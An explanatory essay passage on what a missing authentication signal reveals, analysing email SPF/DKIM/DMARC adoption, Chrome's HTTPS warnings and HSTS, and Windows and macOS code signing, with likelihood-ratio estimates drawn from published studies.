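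Adoption was far lower when measured by domain. In the same month in which Gmail could authenticate 94% of inbound messages, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and found 792,494 with working mail servers. Only 47% of these domains had an SPF record and 1.1% a DMARC policy. They point out that without a policy, a receiver can't tell whether an unsigned message is invalid or just what the domain normally sends. A few large providers such as Yahoo and Outlook send much of all mail, so their decisions quickly changed the share of messages that could be authenticated, while hundreds of thousands of small domains hardly affected it.

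Small domains have been catching up slowly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025; first presented in 2023) examined 12 million domains and found SPF records on 56.5%. Fortra's *DMARC Adoption Trends Q2 2025* reports a "reject" policy on 22.9% of the domains in the top 10 million that publish a DMARC record and have the reports sent to themselves. The share among all domains is presumably lower, since this group has already set up DMARC.

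### Spammers set up authentication too

Harmful coverage (b) was above zero almost from the start. In 2004 the security company CipherTrust checked about two million messages sent to its customers. LinuxSecurity reported that about 5% came from domains with a valid sender record, and that slightly more than half of those were spam. eWeek reported that this group contained 38% more spam than legitimate mail. It also reported that another company, MX Logic, had found that 10% of all spam came with SPF records.

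CipherTrust's result doesn't establish that spammers were adopting SPF faster than legitimate senders, though the company presented it as evidence of this, because it leaves out how much of all mail was spam. Among messages with records, there was 38% more spam than legitimate mail, so spam made up 58% of the total. If spam also made up 58% of all mail, spammers and legitimate senders had adopted SPF at the same rate. If it made up 75%, about 3.9% of spam and 8.4% of legitimate mail had a record, and the likelihood ratio for a missing record was 1.05. If it made up only half, the ratio was 0.98, so a missing record was very slight evidence that a message was legitimate. In all these cases, a receiver could learn practically nothing from a missing record.

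The data were also contested. Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, told a mailing list of network operators that the CipherTrust story contained several big mistakes. SPF records were very uncommon in his own collection of spam, and he saw no reason for spammers to hurry to adopt them, since few sites tested for them.

Receivers gave senders a reason to publish authentication records when they began to penalise messages without them. Microsoft announced that Hotmail would display a notice on messages without a record for Sender ID, a standard related to SPF. MX Logic then found that only 0.14% of the messages it examined came from domains with such a record, and that 83% of those domains sent spam. Its chief technology officer thought that spammers might be trying to avoid the notice. These early counts cover only SPF and Sender ID, but a spammer who owns a domain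 can sign with DKIM nearly as easily.

*Think SPF is widely deployed?*, an undated Microsoft article about the company's own filters, reports that 10% of the messages that got past its blocks on suspicious network addresses were spam. The share was 13% among messages from domains without an SPF record and 6% among those that passed SPF. A missing record therefore raised the odds of spam from 0.111 to 0.149, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Passing SPF lowered the odds by a factor of about 1.7. Microsoft suspected that many of the domains without records belonged to smaller legitimate senders.

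The ratio is this low partly because the address blocks ran first and had already removed most of the bad mail, so a missing record added little information about the mail that remained. The ratio also covers only SPF records, and a message without one may still have had a valid signature.

By 2016, the situation was different for a provider that looks at all incoming mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and half of the spam passes SPF or DKIM. With g at 97.4%, the likelihood ratio of absence is 19, and about 95% of messages that pass neither check are spam. Even if 90% of spam passed, the share would still be 79%. Because spam is so common, most unauthenticated mail can be harmful even when coverage is below the 99% in the hotel's example.

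### The large providers start to require authentication

Email providers first rejected unauthenticated mail when the domain it claimed to come from had asked them to. In 2013, about 80,000 domains had published DMARC policies, and Google was already using them to reject forged mail. By 2016, 162,000 domains had published policies, and Google was rejecting hundreds of millions of unauthenticated messages a week based on them. This didn't require most domains to adopt DMARC, just as rejecting unsigned requests in ChatGPT Agent's name doesn't require most agents to sign theirs.

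Google extended the demand to everyone else in 2022, when it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, published by Google a year later, reported that Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. It also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, many of whom had configured their systems so poorly that attackers could hide among them. Google wanted to force honest senders to authenticate so that less honest mail would look like an attack, which is a different argument from treating each unsigned message as probably harmful.

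The rules took effect in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages within 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts, counting all subdomains together. Anyone who reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, the domain in the From line must match at least one of them, and that domain must have a DMARC record, although "none" is an acceptable policy. Google can therefore refuse an unsigned bulk message even if it passes SPF and the domain's owner has never asked anyone to reject anything. Forwarded and mailing list messages are exempt from the matching rule, so the case that made ADSP fail doesn't recur in the same form.

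Penalties came gradually. A message that lacks SPF or DKIM may go to the spam folder or receive a temporary or permanent error code. A temporary code identifies what the sender needs to fix and delays the message, since the sending server can try again. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections. A sender without a DMARC record faces a milder penalty, losing access to Google's help with delivery problems and possibly receiving a temporary error.

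Yahoo introduced similar requirements in 2024 without Google's fixed threshold. According to Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, Yahoo's Marcel Becker advised any organisation that regularly sends mass mailings to consider itself a bulk sender. Microsoft followed in May 2025 with comparable rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, and it rejects messages that don't comply. Senders can fall short of these rules without hiding anything. In a Mailgun survey, 37% of senders were unfamiliar with the Google and Yahoo rules.

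The effect was large. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports figures that Google released in October 2024: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following best security practice. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, saw 2.5 million domains newly set up authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of that year. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same comparison, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages remained. Google's figures don't separate honest senders who started authenticating from spammers who did the same or gave up, so they are a better measure of compliance than of any fall in abuse.

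The 2016 figure of 97.4% of legitimate mail is the best available guide to coverage before Google's 2022 requirement, though coverage had probably risen by then. Coverage by domain was far lower, with SPF on little more than half of domains. If 2.6% of legitimate mail was still unauthenticated in 2022 and the 75% fall applied equally to it, coverage was roughly 99.3% when the bulk-sender rules took effect, and the highest possible likelihood ratio was about 150. Google's count also includes malicious mail, so the true figure could be a fair amount higher or lower.

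A lot of fraud can still pass authentication. DMARC covers only the exact domain in the From line, so a fraudster can register a domain that resembles the hotel's, sign every message correctly and pass. Google therefore also judges bulk senders by their record. It tells them to keep the share of messages users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Google can enforce this rule because authentication ties each complaint to a domain.

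## Web encryption: how browsers came to warn about plain HTTP

Browsers fetch web pages through HTTP, a protocol from the early 1990s that, like early email, had no protection against eavesdropping or forgery. HTTPS carries the same messages over an encrypted connection, and a website needs a certificate to offer it. For years, Google's Chrome marked HTTPS sites with a lock and other sites with only a neutral symbol. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before opening a public website without HTTPS.

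### What HTTPS and a certificate prove

Suppose the traveller opens the Lisbon hotel's website, hotel.example, to look up the booking. The hotel's server sends its public key in a certificate for hotel.example, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates. The server also signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key, which an impostor with only a copy of the certificate couldn't do. The browser checks both signatures and compares the name in the certificate with the one in the address bar. The browser and server then agree on new keys and encrypt everything that follows.

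According to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), HTTPS prevents outsiders from reading or changing the traffic and lets the browser verify that it has reached the server it meant to reach. This check covers only the name in the address bar. If a link takes the traveller to a fraudster's copy of the site at hotel-booking.example, HTTPS gives them a private connection to the fraudster.

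Without HTTPS, a site's connection is always exposed, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network could read or rewrite the page. This is true however many other sites use encryption. Whether the site is malicious is a separate question, and plain HTTP is only evidence about it. The likelihood ratio of absence measures how strong that evidence is. Chrome's warnings are about the exposed connection, although many users take them as a judgment of the site itself.

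### Few people notice a missing lock

HTTPS was once so rare that Internet Explorer showed a message when a connection was secure, according to a Google post that Chrome Unboxed quotes. Browsers later settled on a lock icon, and users had to notice when it was missing.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether people would still enter their bank passwords when the browser's signs of encryption were missing. They asked 67 customers of one bank, nearly all of them university students, to carry out online banking tasks. Some played a role with a test account, while 28 used their own accounts. For one task, software on the study laptop removed the lock and the "https" in the address bar, as an attacker intercepting traffic might. The researchers could verify what 63 participants did, and all 63 entered their passwords, including 27 using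 their own accounts.

The researchers then put a maintenance notice in place of the picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank told customers to look for before logging in. Of 60 participants, 58 logged in anyway. Finally, the researchers replaced the login page with a full-page warning from Internet Explorer 7, then new. The warning stopped 27 of 57 participants, including 14 of the 22 who were using their own accounts.

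The full-page warning always came last, when participants may already have been suspicious, so the experiment can't show how much more effective it was. The bank had also taught its customers to look at their picture rather than the lock. Still, about half of the participants stopped when they had to click through a warning, while nobody stopped because the lock was missing. Schechter's participants probably didn't notice that anything was missing, whereas the receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues knew that the sender had stayed silent.

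Google's researchers later studied whether a visible label would help. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) used a browser extension to ask Chrome users what the symbol next to the web address meant. They got 733 answers about the green lock and 596 about the white page symbol that Chrome then showed for plain HTTP. Almost everyone connected the lock with security. Only 21% said the white page meant something was not secure, while 8% thought it marked a regular web page and 9% connected it with the small logo that websites can display. Most respondents were men under 35, and many came from technology news sites, so the general public probably understood even less.

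The team then tested 40 icons on 1,000 people and combinations of icons and words on another 6,462. When a mocked-up address bar showed a black circle and the word "http", 21% said they would browse normally and 38% said they would leave. With "Not secure" in place of "http", 9% said they would browse normally and 58% said they would leave. Respondents had been told to look at the label, so their answers overstate its effect on someone who is busy booking a room. Google adopted "Not secure" for Chrome but planned to introduce it gradually, because Felt and colleagues did not want to frighten people away from the internet.

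### What raised adoption before the warnings

HTTPS adoption looks very different depending on whether one counts page loads or websites. Even page loads can mislead, as Felt and colleagues illustrated in their 2017 measurements. Alice and Bob both search for cats on Google, which uses HTTPS, and visit the same nine results, which don't. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads use HTTPS. Bob returns to Google after each result, so his share is 50%.

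In February 2017, HTTPS accounted for most page loads on desktop computers in both Chrome and Firefox. The share varied widely by region. In Chrome on Windows, it was 63% in the United States and 29% in South Korea. Among about a million of the most visited websites, only 40% offered HTTPS, and 10% sent visitors to it by default. As with email, a few large organisations that had adopted encryption early accounted for much of the traffic.

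HTTPS adoption was rising quickly before Chrome showed its first warning in January 2017. Over the preceding year, the share of 100 leading non-Google websites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44%. Among a million sites, the share that offered HTTPS rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017. Google had announced the warning in September 2016, so some site owners may have switched in anticipation, but the rise had mostly other causes.

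One change was that certificates became free and easy to install. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the slow spread of web encryption to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, removed much of that complexity. A website's software requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain (for instance, by publishing a file that Let's Encrypt specifies), and then installs and renews the certificate automatically. By January 2017, Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates.

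Google also gave encrypted sites a slight boost in search rankings from August 2014 and began indexing HTTPS pages by default in December 2015, according to VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking HTTP sites that transmit passwords or credit cards*. Browser makers meanwhile restricted some features to HTTPS. One was access to the visitor's location, so a hotel needed a certificate for its website to give guests directions from where they were. Another was Service Workers, programs that run in the background and can let a site work offline.

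Felt and colleagues credit such features and public demand for the growth among popular sites, and Let's Encrypt and website builders such as Squarespace for the growth among small ones. This is informed opinion, since they didn't measure the causes separately. A site benefited from all of these incentives even if none of its visitors ever looked for the lock. Because every browser could already check certificates, the first sites to adopt HTTPS didn't have to wait for anyone to start verifying.

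### Chrome's warnings, step by step

In *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016), Google said Chrome would first label HTTP pages that collected passwords or card numbers as not secure, and eventually all HTTP pages. VentureBeat's *Chrome 56 arrives with warning for HTTP password and credit card webpages* confirms the first step shipped, and Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) says Chrome began labeling all HTTP sites in 2018.

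The adoption figures for later years come from Google's transparency report, which counts page loads in Chrome. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) summarises this data, in which HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the operating system, and has barely changed since.

| Date | Change in Chrome | HTTPS adoption around that date |
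|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Labels HTTP pages that collect passwords or card numbers "Not secure" | Page loads: more than half on desktop. Sites: 40% of the top million offer HTTPS, 10% by default |
| October 2017 | Adds the label when a user types into a form on an HTTP page | Page loads: between the early 2017 level and 95% |
| 2018 | Labels all HTTP pages | Page loads: still between the early 2017 level and 95% |
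| 2023 | Replaces the lock with a neutral icon | Page loads: over 95% on Windows |
| October 2026 | Asks all users before opening a public HTTP site, unless they have turned the setting off | Page loads on public sites (October 2025): nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |

Plain HTTP connections were just as exposed in 2015 as they are now, but wider adoption of HTTPS made it practical to interrupt users with warnings. If Chrome warned about every HTTP page, someone who opens 100 pages a day would see 50 warnings when half of those pages use HTTPS, and two when 98% do. The 2017 paper by Felt and colleagues mentions the risk that users who constantly see a frightening symbol stop reacting to it. Google therefore began with a small label on the most sensitive pages and took nearly ten years to reach a warning that users have to click through.

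*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why Google no longer considers the label sufficient. Users overlook it. It never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS page, although an attacker could hijack that first step. It also appears only after the browser has connected, when the user's data has already been exposed.

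The new warning shipped on schedule. Google offered it as an option from 2022, turned it on earlier in 2026 for users of Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode, and announced on 21 October 2026 that it had extended it to everyone. Chrome first tries to connect over HTTPS. If that fails and the site seems to be available over HTTP, Chrome asks whether to continue. It remembers the answer for 15 days, and the 15 days restart at each visit, according to *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Someone who regularly uses an HTTP site may therefore see the warning only once.

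Users rarely see the warnings. In a 2025 trial, the median user saw fewer than one a week and the user at the 95th percentile fewer than three. In *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes similar figures from Google for the early rollout. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more, while mobile users see even fewer. Google hasn't said how many people click through, which would show whether the warning changes behaviour more than the label did.

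Chrome makes an exception for private sites, such as a company's internal pages or the settings page of a home router. Certificate authorities can't easily vouch for these because the same name or address, such as 192.168.0.1, can belong to different machines on different networks. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to tamper with the traffic. The exception largely avoids Dye's problem of telling inability from reluctance, because Chrome can identify the addresses that can't readily get a certificate.

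Excluding private sites also raises measured HTTPS coverage, which on Linux goes from 84% of page loads to nearly 97%. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the companies behind the remaining public HTTP traffic had never given switching any attention, although it was not especially difficult for them. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page. Even at this level of coverage, neglect is a common reason for a missing certificate.

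Users can switch the warning off, and companies can exempt particular sites for their staff. Safari, Firefox and Edge have similar warnings, but only as an option.

### HSTS: how one site makes its own plain HTTP suspect

A warning that users can dismiss doesn't fully protect the hotel's guests. An attacker on the airport Wi-Fi could block the encrypted connection to hotel.example. Chrome would then offer plain HTTP, and a traveller in a hurry might accept. The hotel can prevent this with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a standard published in 2012.

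When a browser visits the hotel's site over HTTPS, the server sends an instruction to use only HTTPS for a stated period, such as a year. The browser stores the instruction, and if an encrypted connection fails during that period, it shows an error and doesn't offer plain HTTP. On a first visit the browser has no stored instruction, and an attacker could keep it from ever receiving one. Browsers therefore come with a built-in list of sites that have asked to be reached only over HTTPS.

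HSTS is a signing policy, much like a DMARC policy of rejecting unauthenticated mail. Once the hotel has promised to use HTTPS, a plain HTTP page in its name is suspect, whether or not other hotels use HTTPS. This kind of policy works more reliably for the web than for email, because hardly any legitimate service needs to alter a web page on its way to the browser, the way a mailing list alters a message. One harmless exception is a public Wi-Fi network, which often shows its login page in place of the site the traveller asked for. The browser can't always tell this from an attack, but it can refuse the page in both cases with little inconvenience to the traveller.

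Few sites had made such a promise when Chrome's warnings began. In February 2017, 3% of the million sites that Felt and colleagues examined used HSTS, and 0.3% were on the built-in list. The general warning gives some protection to visitors to the other sites, including those whose owners have never heard of HSTS.

Browsers are also much stricter about invalid certificates than about missing ones. An expired certificate has long triggered a full-page warning, while a site with no certificate got a neutral symbol and later a label. The DKIM standard for email, by contrast, treats a failed signature exactly like a missing one. The difference makes sense because an address that begins with "https" indicates that the site should have a valid certificate, while ordinary email gives the receiver no reason to expect a valid signature.

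A browser can also stop accepting a site's certificate when the site itself hasn't changed. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on a certificate authority's ECDSA P-256 key. The change is part of Google's effort to move the web to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. A site that still uses such a certificate after that date will look worse to Chrome users than one that never had a certificate, though its owner may only have failed to replace it.

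### Phishing sites got certificates too

A phishing site imitates a real one to steal passwords or card details. HTTPS was once some evidence that a site was honest, because certificates were too difficult for a typical phishing site to obtain. By 2016 it was no longer unusual for malicious sites to have one, and Felt and colleagues decided not to design their icons as a defence against phishing. In a 2023 post quoted by 9to5Google, Google said that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. Automation had made certificates easy to get for both honest small businesses and fraudsters, since a basic certificate requires only control of a domain.

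Made-up figures for phishing sites illustrate this change. Suppose that when 40% of honest sites offered HTTPS, 5% of phishing sites did. HTTPS then divided the odds that a site was phishing by eight, while its absence multiplied them by only about 1.6. If 98% of honest sites and 95% of phishing sites now have HTTPS, its presence lowers the odds by just 3%. Its absence multiplies them by 2.5, which would raise odds of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,000.

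Even that modest increase is uncertain, because "nearly all" could mean that 95% of phishing sites have HTTPS or that 99% do. The likelihood ratio of absence is 2.5 at the first figure but 0.5 at the second, which would make a site without HTTPS less likely to be a phishing site than one with it. When almost everyone signs, the ratio depends on the few per cent in each group who don't, and small errors in measuring them can reverse the conclusion.

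Many users still took the lock to mean that a site was honest. *It builds trust with the customers*, a study of how people perceive the icon, found that they often saw it as a guarantee of a website's general privacy, security and trustworthiness. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood the lock's precise meaning, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. The FBI and other organisations published advice that a lock doesn't mean a website is safe. Google concluded that the lock had become misleading now that HTTPS was normal, and replaced it with a neutral icon in Chrome 117.

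Certificate authorities also sell Extended Validation certificates, for which they check the identity of the organisation as well as its control of the domain. The industry expected these to be a strong defence against phishing, but Felt and colleagues cite one experiment in which they didn't help users spot attacks and another in which the browser's display of them didn't influence decisions about online purchases. Many popular sites never bought one. Chrome identifies malicious sites through Safe Browsing, a Google service that supplies browsers with verdicts on phishing and malware sites. It can warn the traveller about hotel-booking.example even if the fraudster's certificate is valid.

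## Signed programs on Windows and macOS

A browser can warn about an unencrypted site but can't control it, whereas an operating system decides which programs run on the computer. Windows refuses to load unsigned drivers and warns about unfamiliar applications. macOS blocks downloaded applications that Apple hasn't scanned, unless the user goes through several steps to override the block. Makers of unwanted and malicious software have learned to sign their programs too. In one large collection of downloads from 2014, they did so more often than legitimate developers.

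### How a developer signs a program

Suppose a two-person company makes a Windows program that prints registration cards, and the Lisbon hotel downloads it. Before releasing the program, the developers buy a certificate from a certificate authority, which checks who they are. They sign the program and attach the signature and certificate to the file so the hotel's computer can check both. Microsoft's standard for this is Authenticode.

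Certificates usually expire after one to three years, and developers can't replace the certificate in copies that customers already have. So they can ask a timestamping service to add a signed record of when it received the signature. If that date falls within the certificate's lifetime, Windows normally accepts the signature indefinitely.

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate if someone steals the key or uses it to sign malware. Revocation takes effect from a date the authority chooses, and files with an earlier timestamp stay valid. If the authority picks too late a date, some malware signatures remain valid. The authority can avoid this by backdating the revocation to the day it issued the certificate, but this also invalidates every legitimate program signed with the same certificate.

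### Drivers: Windows refuses

A driver is a program that lets Windows operate a piece of hardware, such as the hotel's scanner. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious code can do the most damage. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have required drivers to be signed.

For years, developers could sign Windows kernel drivers with certificates from outside authorities that Microsoft had approved. Waxman (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security*, explains that this "cross-signed" programme failed because the authorities vetted developers with varying care, nobody checked the code, and thieves stole developers' keys. Microsoft closed the programme in 2021, but Windows continued to load many of the drivers signed under it.

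The April 2026 update began to end this on recent versions of Windows 11 and on Windows Server 2025. Kernel drivers must now either have passed Microsoft's certification or appear on a list of reputable older drivers. To certify a driver, Microsoft checks the developer's identity, scans the driver for malware, requires compatibility tests and then signs it.

Enforcement starts separately on each computer. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, Windows at first loads drivers that would fail the policy and only records them. It starts blocking after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on servers) without a failure, and any failure resets the count. In effect, Windows measures legitimate coverage (g) for one computer's drivers and enforces the rule only where it has found no exceptions. The method can still miss rarely used hardware, so if the hotel connects an old scanner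 once a year, Windows may block its driver.

The owner can't exempt individual drivers from the policy. To turn it off, the owner has to disable a startup protection called Secure Boot, delete the policy files by hand and restart. Companies can allow drivers they built for internal use, but only with a signed policy of their own.

Refusing to load an uncertified driver can be the least harmful response even when the driver is unlikely to be malicious, because a malicious kernel driver can take over the whole computer and few honest drivers remain to be blocked after the trial period.

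### SmartScreen: a signature gives a developer a reputation

Windows is more lenient with ordinary applications. SmartScreen checks downloaded files against two records, one for the publisher and one for the exact file. According to Microsoft's current guidance, a new unsigned program triggers the message "Windows protected your PC", and the user has to choose "Run anyway" to open it. A new signed program also triggers a warning, but that warning shows the publisher's verified name. The warnings stop once enough people have installed the file without trouble, which can take several weeks and hundreds of installations.

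Signing helps most when developers release an update. If the developers of the hotel's program sign both versions with the same identity, the new version can benefit from the old one's reputation. An unsigned program has to build its reputation from zero with every update. SmartScreen therefore uses a certificate much as mail providers use an authenticated domain, and new developers have to accept some distrust at first, like the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

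Some publishers could once skip this stage by buying an Extended Validation certificate. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), on the blog text/plain, reports that files signed with one had a good reputation by default from about 2013 to 2019. Each certificate now has to build its own reputation.

Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11, blocks unsigned programs unless they have a good reputation. It checks all executable files, including those that didn't come from the internet.

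### Gatekeeper: a signature and a scan

Apple issues the certificates for Mac developers itself. Its notarization service scans signed applications for malware and issues a ticket for each one if it finds none. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded applications, looks for both the certificate and the ticket. By default it allows only notarized applications to run, according to *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026).

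Until 2024, users could get past Gatekeeper by Control-clicking an application and choosing "Open". Apple removed this shortcut in macOS Sequoia. According to iDownloadBlog, users now have to open the Privacy & Security settings, press a button, confirm, and enter an administrator's password. They have to do this only the first time they run the application.

Gruber (2024), a longtime writer on Apple, asked what evidence there was that the old shortcut had been inadequate. He argued that the inexperienced users Gatekeeper is meant to protect didn't know about it. But a fraudster could explain the shortcut in one sentence on a download page, and the longer procedure at least gives the victim more chances to stop.

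Making exceptions harder can also lead people to switch off the whole check. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gatekeeper and notarization in Sequoia* (2024) notes that many Mac users had disabled Gatekeeper and forgotten to turn it back on. Someone who does this to run one unsigned application loses the protection for every later download.

### How often harmless and malicious programs are signed

The best single source for both coverages is a Trend Micro study by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*. They recorded about 3 million downloads on 1.1 million computers between January and August 2014, counting only files that users ran. They labelled a file malicious if at least one of ten leading antivirus products detected it, and benign if it was on a list of known software or if every product still found it clean almost two years later.

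The last column of the table compares each kind of malicious file with the benign ones.

| Type of file | Share with a valid signature | Likelihood ratio of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 30.7% | – |
| All malicious | 66% | 0.49 |
| Droppers, which install other malware | 85.6% | 0.21 |
| Potentially unwanted programs | 76.0% | 0.35 |
| Ransomware | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| Bots, which give an attacker remote control | 1.5% | 1.4 |
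| Bankers, which steal bank logins | 1.2% | 1.4 |

In this sample, a missing signature halved the odds that a file was malicious. Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns* suggests that the types differ so much because certificates cost money, so attackers buy them for the programs that the victim has to open first. They have less reason to sign a bot that arrives later, on an already infected computer. The meaning of a missing signature therefore depends on whether the hotel finds the file in its downloads folder or already running on its server.

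However, the researchers excluded updates from Microsoft and other major vendors, which are usually signed, so the true g was probably higher. If it was above 66%, the ratio would exceed 1. They also couldn't label 83% of the downloaded files. If all the unlabelled files were benign, the ratio would be about 0.55, and if all were malicious, about 0.85. The ratio could still exceed 1 if the unlabelled malicious files were mostly unsigned and the benign ones mostly signed.

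Data from the security company Symantec give a second, rougher estimate. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, found signer information for 1.05 million of the 70.3 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged, or 1.5%. In a wider collection of 588 million programs, they identified the certificate authority for 38.6 million, or 6.6%. If most of those programs were harmless, the ratio is about 1.05. This is closer to 1 than the first estimate, which was below 1. Neither study supports treating an unsigned program as probably malicious.

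The disagreement comes partly from what researchers count as malicious. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) examined about 356,000 suspicious Windows files from 2006 to early 2015, of which 142,513 were signed. It separated malware, such as bots and trojans, from potentially unwanted programs, such as adware, by the names antivirus products gave them. Its figures imply that about 85% of the unwanted programs were signed, but only 9% of the malware was. Many of the malware signatures were fake. Only 37% of the signed malware had ever had a certificate from a real authority, compared with 99.8% of the signed unwanted programs.

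A company that makes adware often operates openly, so it can buy a certificate in its own name. Unwanted programs therefore raise b, and a verifier checking only for malware would use a much lower figure. Kotzias and colleagues had no comparable sample of harmless programs, so their data can't give a value for g.

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, compared 3.2 million malicious files with 15.2 million benign ones. It included only signed files, so it can't be used to estimate what share of malicious or benign files are signed. The usable estimates are therefore more than a decade old, and both Microsoft's rules and attackers' habits have changed since.

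### How attackers get valid signatures

The easiest way to make malware look signed is to copy a signature from another program. The copied signature doesn't match the malware's hash, so Windows reports an unknown developer. About 82% of the 1.3 million signed malware files that Zhao and colleagues examined had signatures that didn't match the file or that Windows couldn't recognise. But Kim and colleagues found that 34 antivirus products could miss known malware that carried a signature copied from a legitimate program. Those products treated an invalid signature as more trustworthy than a missing one, the mistake that the DKIM standard for email tries to prevent.

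Other attackers steal a developer's private key. Kim and colleagues suspected theft when the same certificate had signed both malware and harmless programs. They found 72 such certificates and confirmed the theft with eight publishers, five of which hadn't known about it. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, carried signatures made with keys from two Taiwanese chip companies.

Attackers can also deceive the certificate authority. Kim and colleagues identified 27 certificates that authorities had issued to people impersonating real companies. Other attackers set up shell companies, and makers of unwanted programs apply for certificates through many firms. OutBrowse, one of the largest in the sample of Kotzias and colleagues, used 40 companies in six countries to obtain 97 certificates, at an estimated cost of $27,300.

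In the most recent cases, criminals have abused the platforms' own services. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that sold signatures to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. It obtained them from Artifact Signing, Microsoft's signing service for developers. The identities it used belonged to people in the United States and Canada, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service*. Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 of the group's certificates and disrupted the operation in May 2026.

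Apple's scan also lets some malware through. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac malware, found password-stealing programs that Apple had notarized even though many antivirus products already recognised them. Apple notarized programs from some malware families repeatedly.

### Why revocation doesn't solve the problem

Certificate authorities can withdraw trust from a certificate by revoking it, but they revoke few of those used to sign malware. In 2015, Kotzias and colleagues found that authorities had revoked 17% of them. Across all the revocations they studied, the average delay was 133 days. Eleven years later, Zhao and colleagues found almost the same share, 17.6% of 11,797 certificates. Of the revoked certificates they could check against timestamps, 24% had a revocation date that was too late, so the signatures on some of the malware remained valid.

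A certificate authority sometimes can't revoke a certificate. It has to sign its list of revoked certificates, and Windows expects that signature to come from the certificate that issued the one being revoked. If the issuing certificate has expired, the authority may have destroyed the key it needs to sign the list. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can't be revoked for this reason "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of the abused certificates still unrevoked met the conditions. If malware signed with one was timestamped, its signature can stay valid indefinitely.

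Attackers also come back under new names. After the certificate authority Sectigo revoked two certificates belonging to one group, the group used fake identities to obtain 16 more from it, and Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of those. SmartScreen limits the damage because a new certificate starts without a reputation. An attacker has to build a good record before each campaign or persuade victims to ignore the warning.

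### What this costs small developers

The same rule burdens honest newcomers. Zhao and colleagues give a price of $539 for a one-year certificate from DigiCert, a leading authority. A volunteer who gives away a program may reasonably decline to pay that, in which case the signature is missing because of the price. SmartScreen's rules make this worse for open-source projects with few users. If a project releases an unsigned version every two weeks to 200 people, each version may be obsolete before enough people have installed it for SmartScreen to drop the warning.

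Microsoft now offers a signing service, Artifact Signing, for about $10 a month. Applications in Microsoft's Store never trigger a SmartScreen warning, but paying for signing doesn't immediately stop the warnings for programs distributed elsewhere. A small German software company, it audiotranskription (2026), wrote on Microsoft's support forum in April 2026 that its installers had triggered warnings for more than four months after it renewed its certificate. The old certificate had a full reputation, but the new one had a different key. Weber (2026), another developer, reported warnings for programs signed with Artifact Signing.

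Microsoft says that reputation grows with downloads, and according to its guidance, developers cannot request a review of consumer software. But Microsoft's support staff told a developer quoted in the forum thread *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates* that submitting a file for malware analysis would build its reputation faster.

Apple advises developers who distribute software outside its store to have it notarized. It also accepts submissions from people other than the developer, so a volunteer with a developer account can notarize an open-source application for everyone who uses it. The Eclectic Light Company says this was common in the early years of notarization. A program whose author can't or won't pay can therefore still be signed if someone else is willing to vouch for it.

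### What a website can't copy

Microsoft could tighten its driver rule because it controls almost every step. It certifies developers, signs their drivers and decides what Windows loads. It also used two years of data on billions of driver loads to decide which older drivers to keep trusting. It could therefore give honest developers a way to comply, make exceptions for some who hadn't, and delay enforcement on computers that still needed the old drivers.

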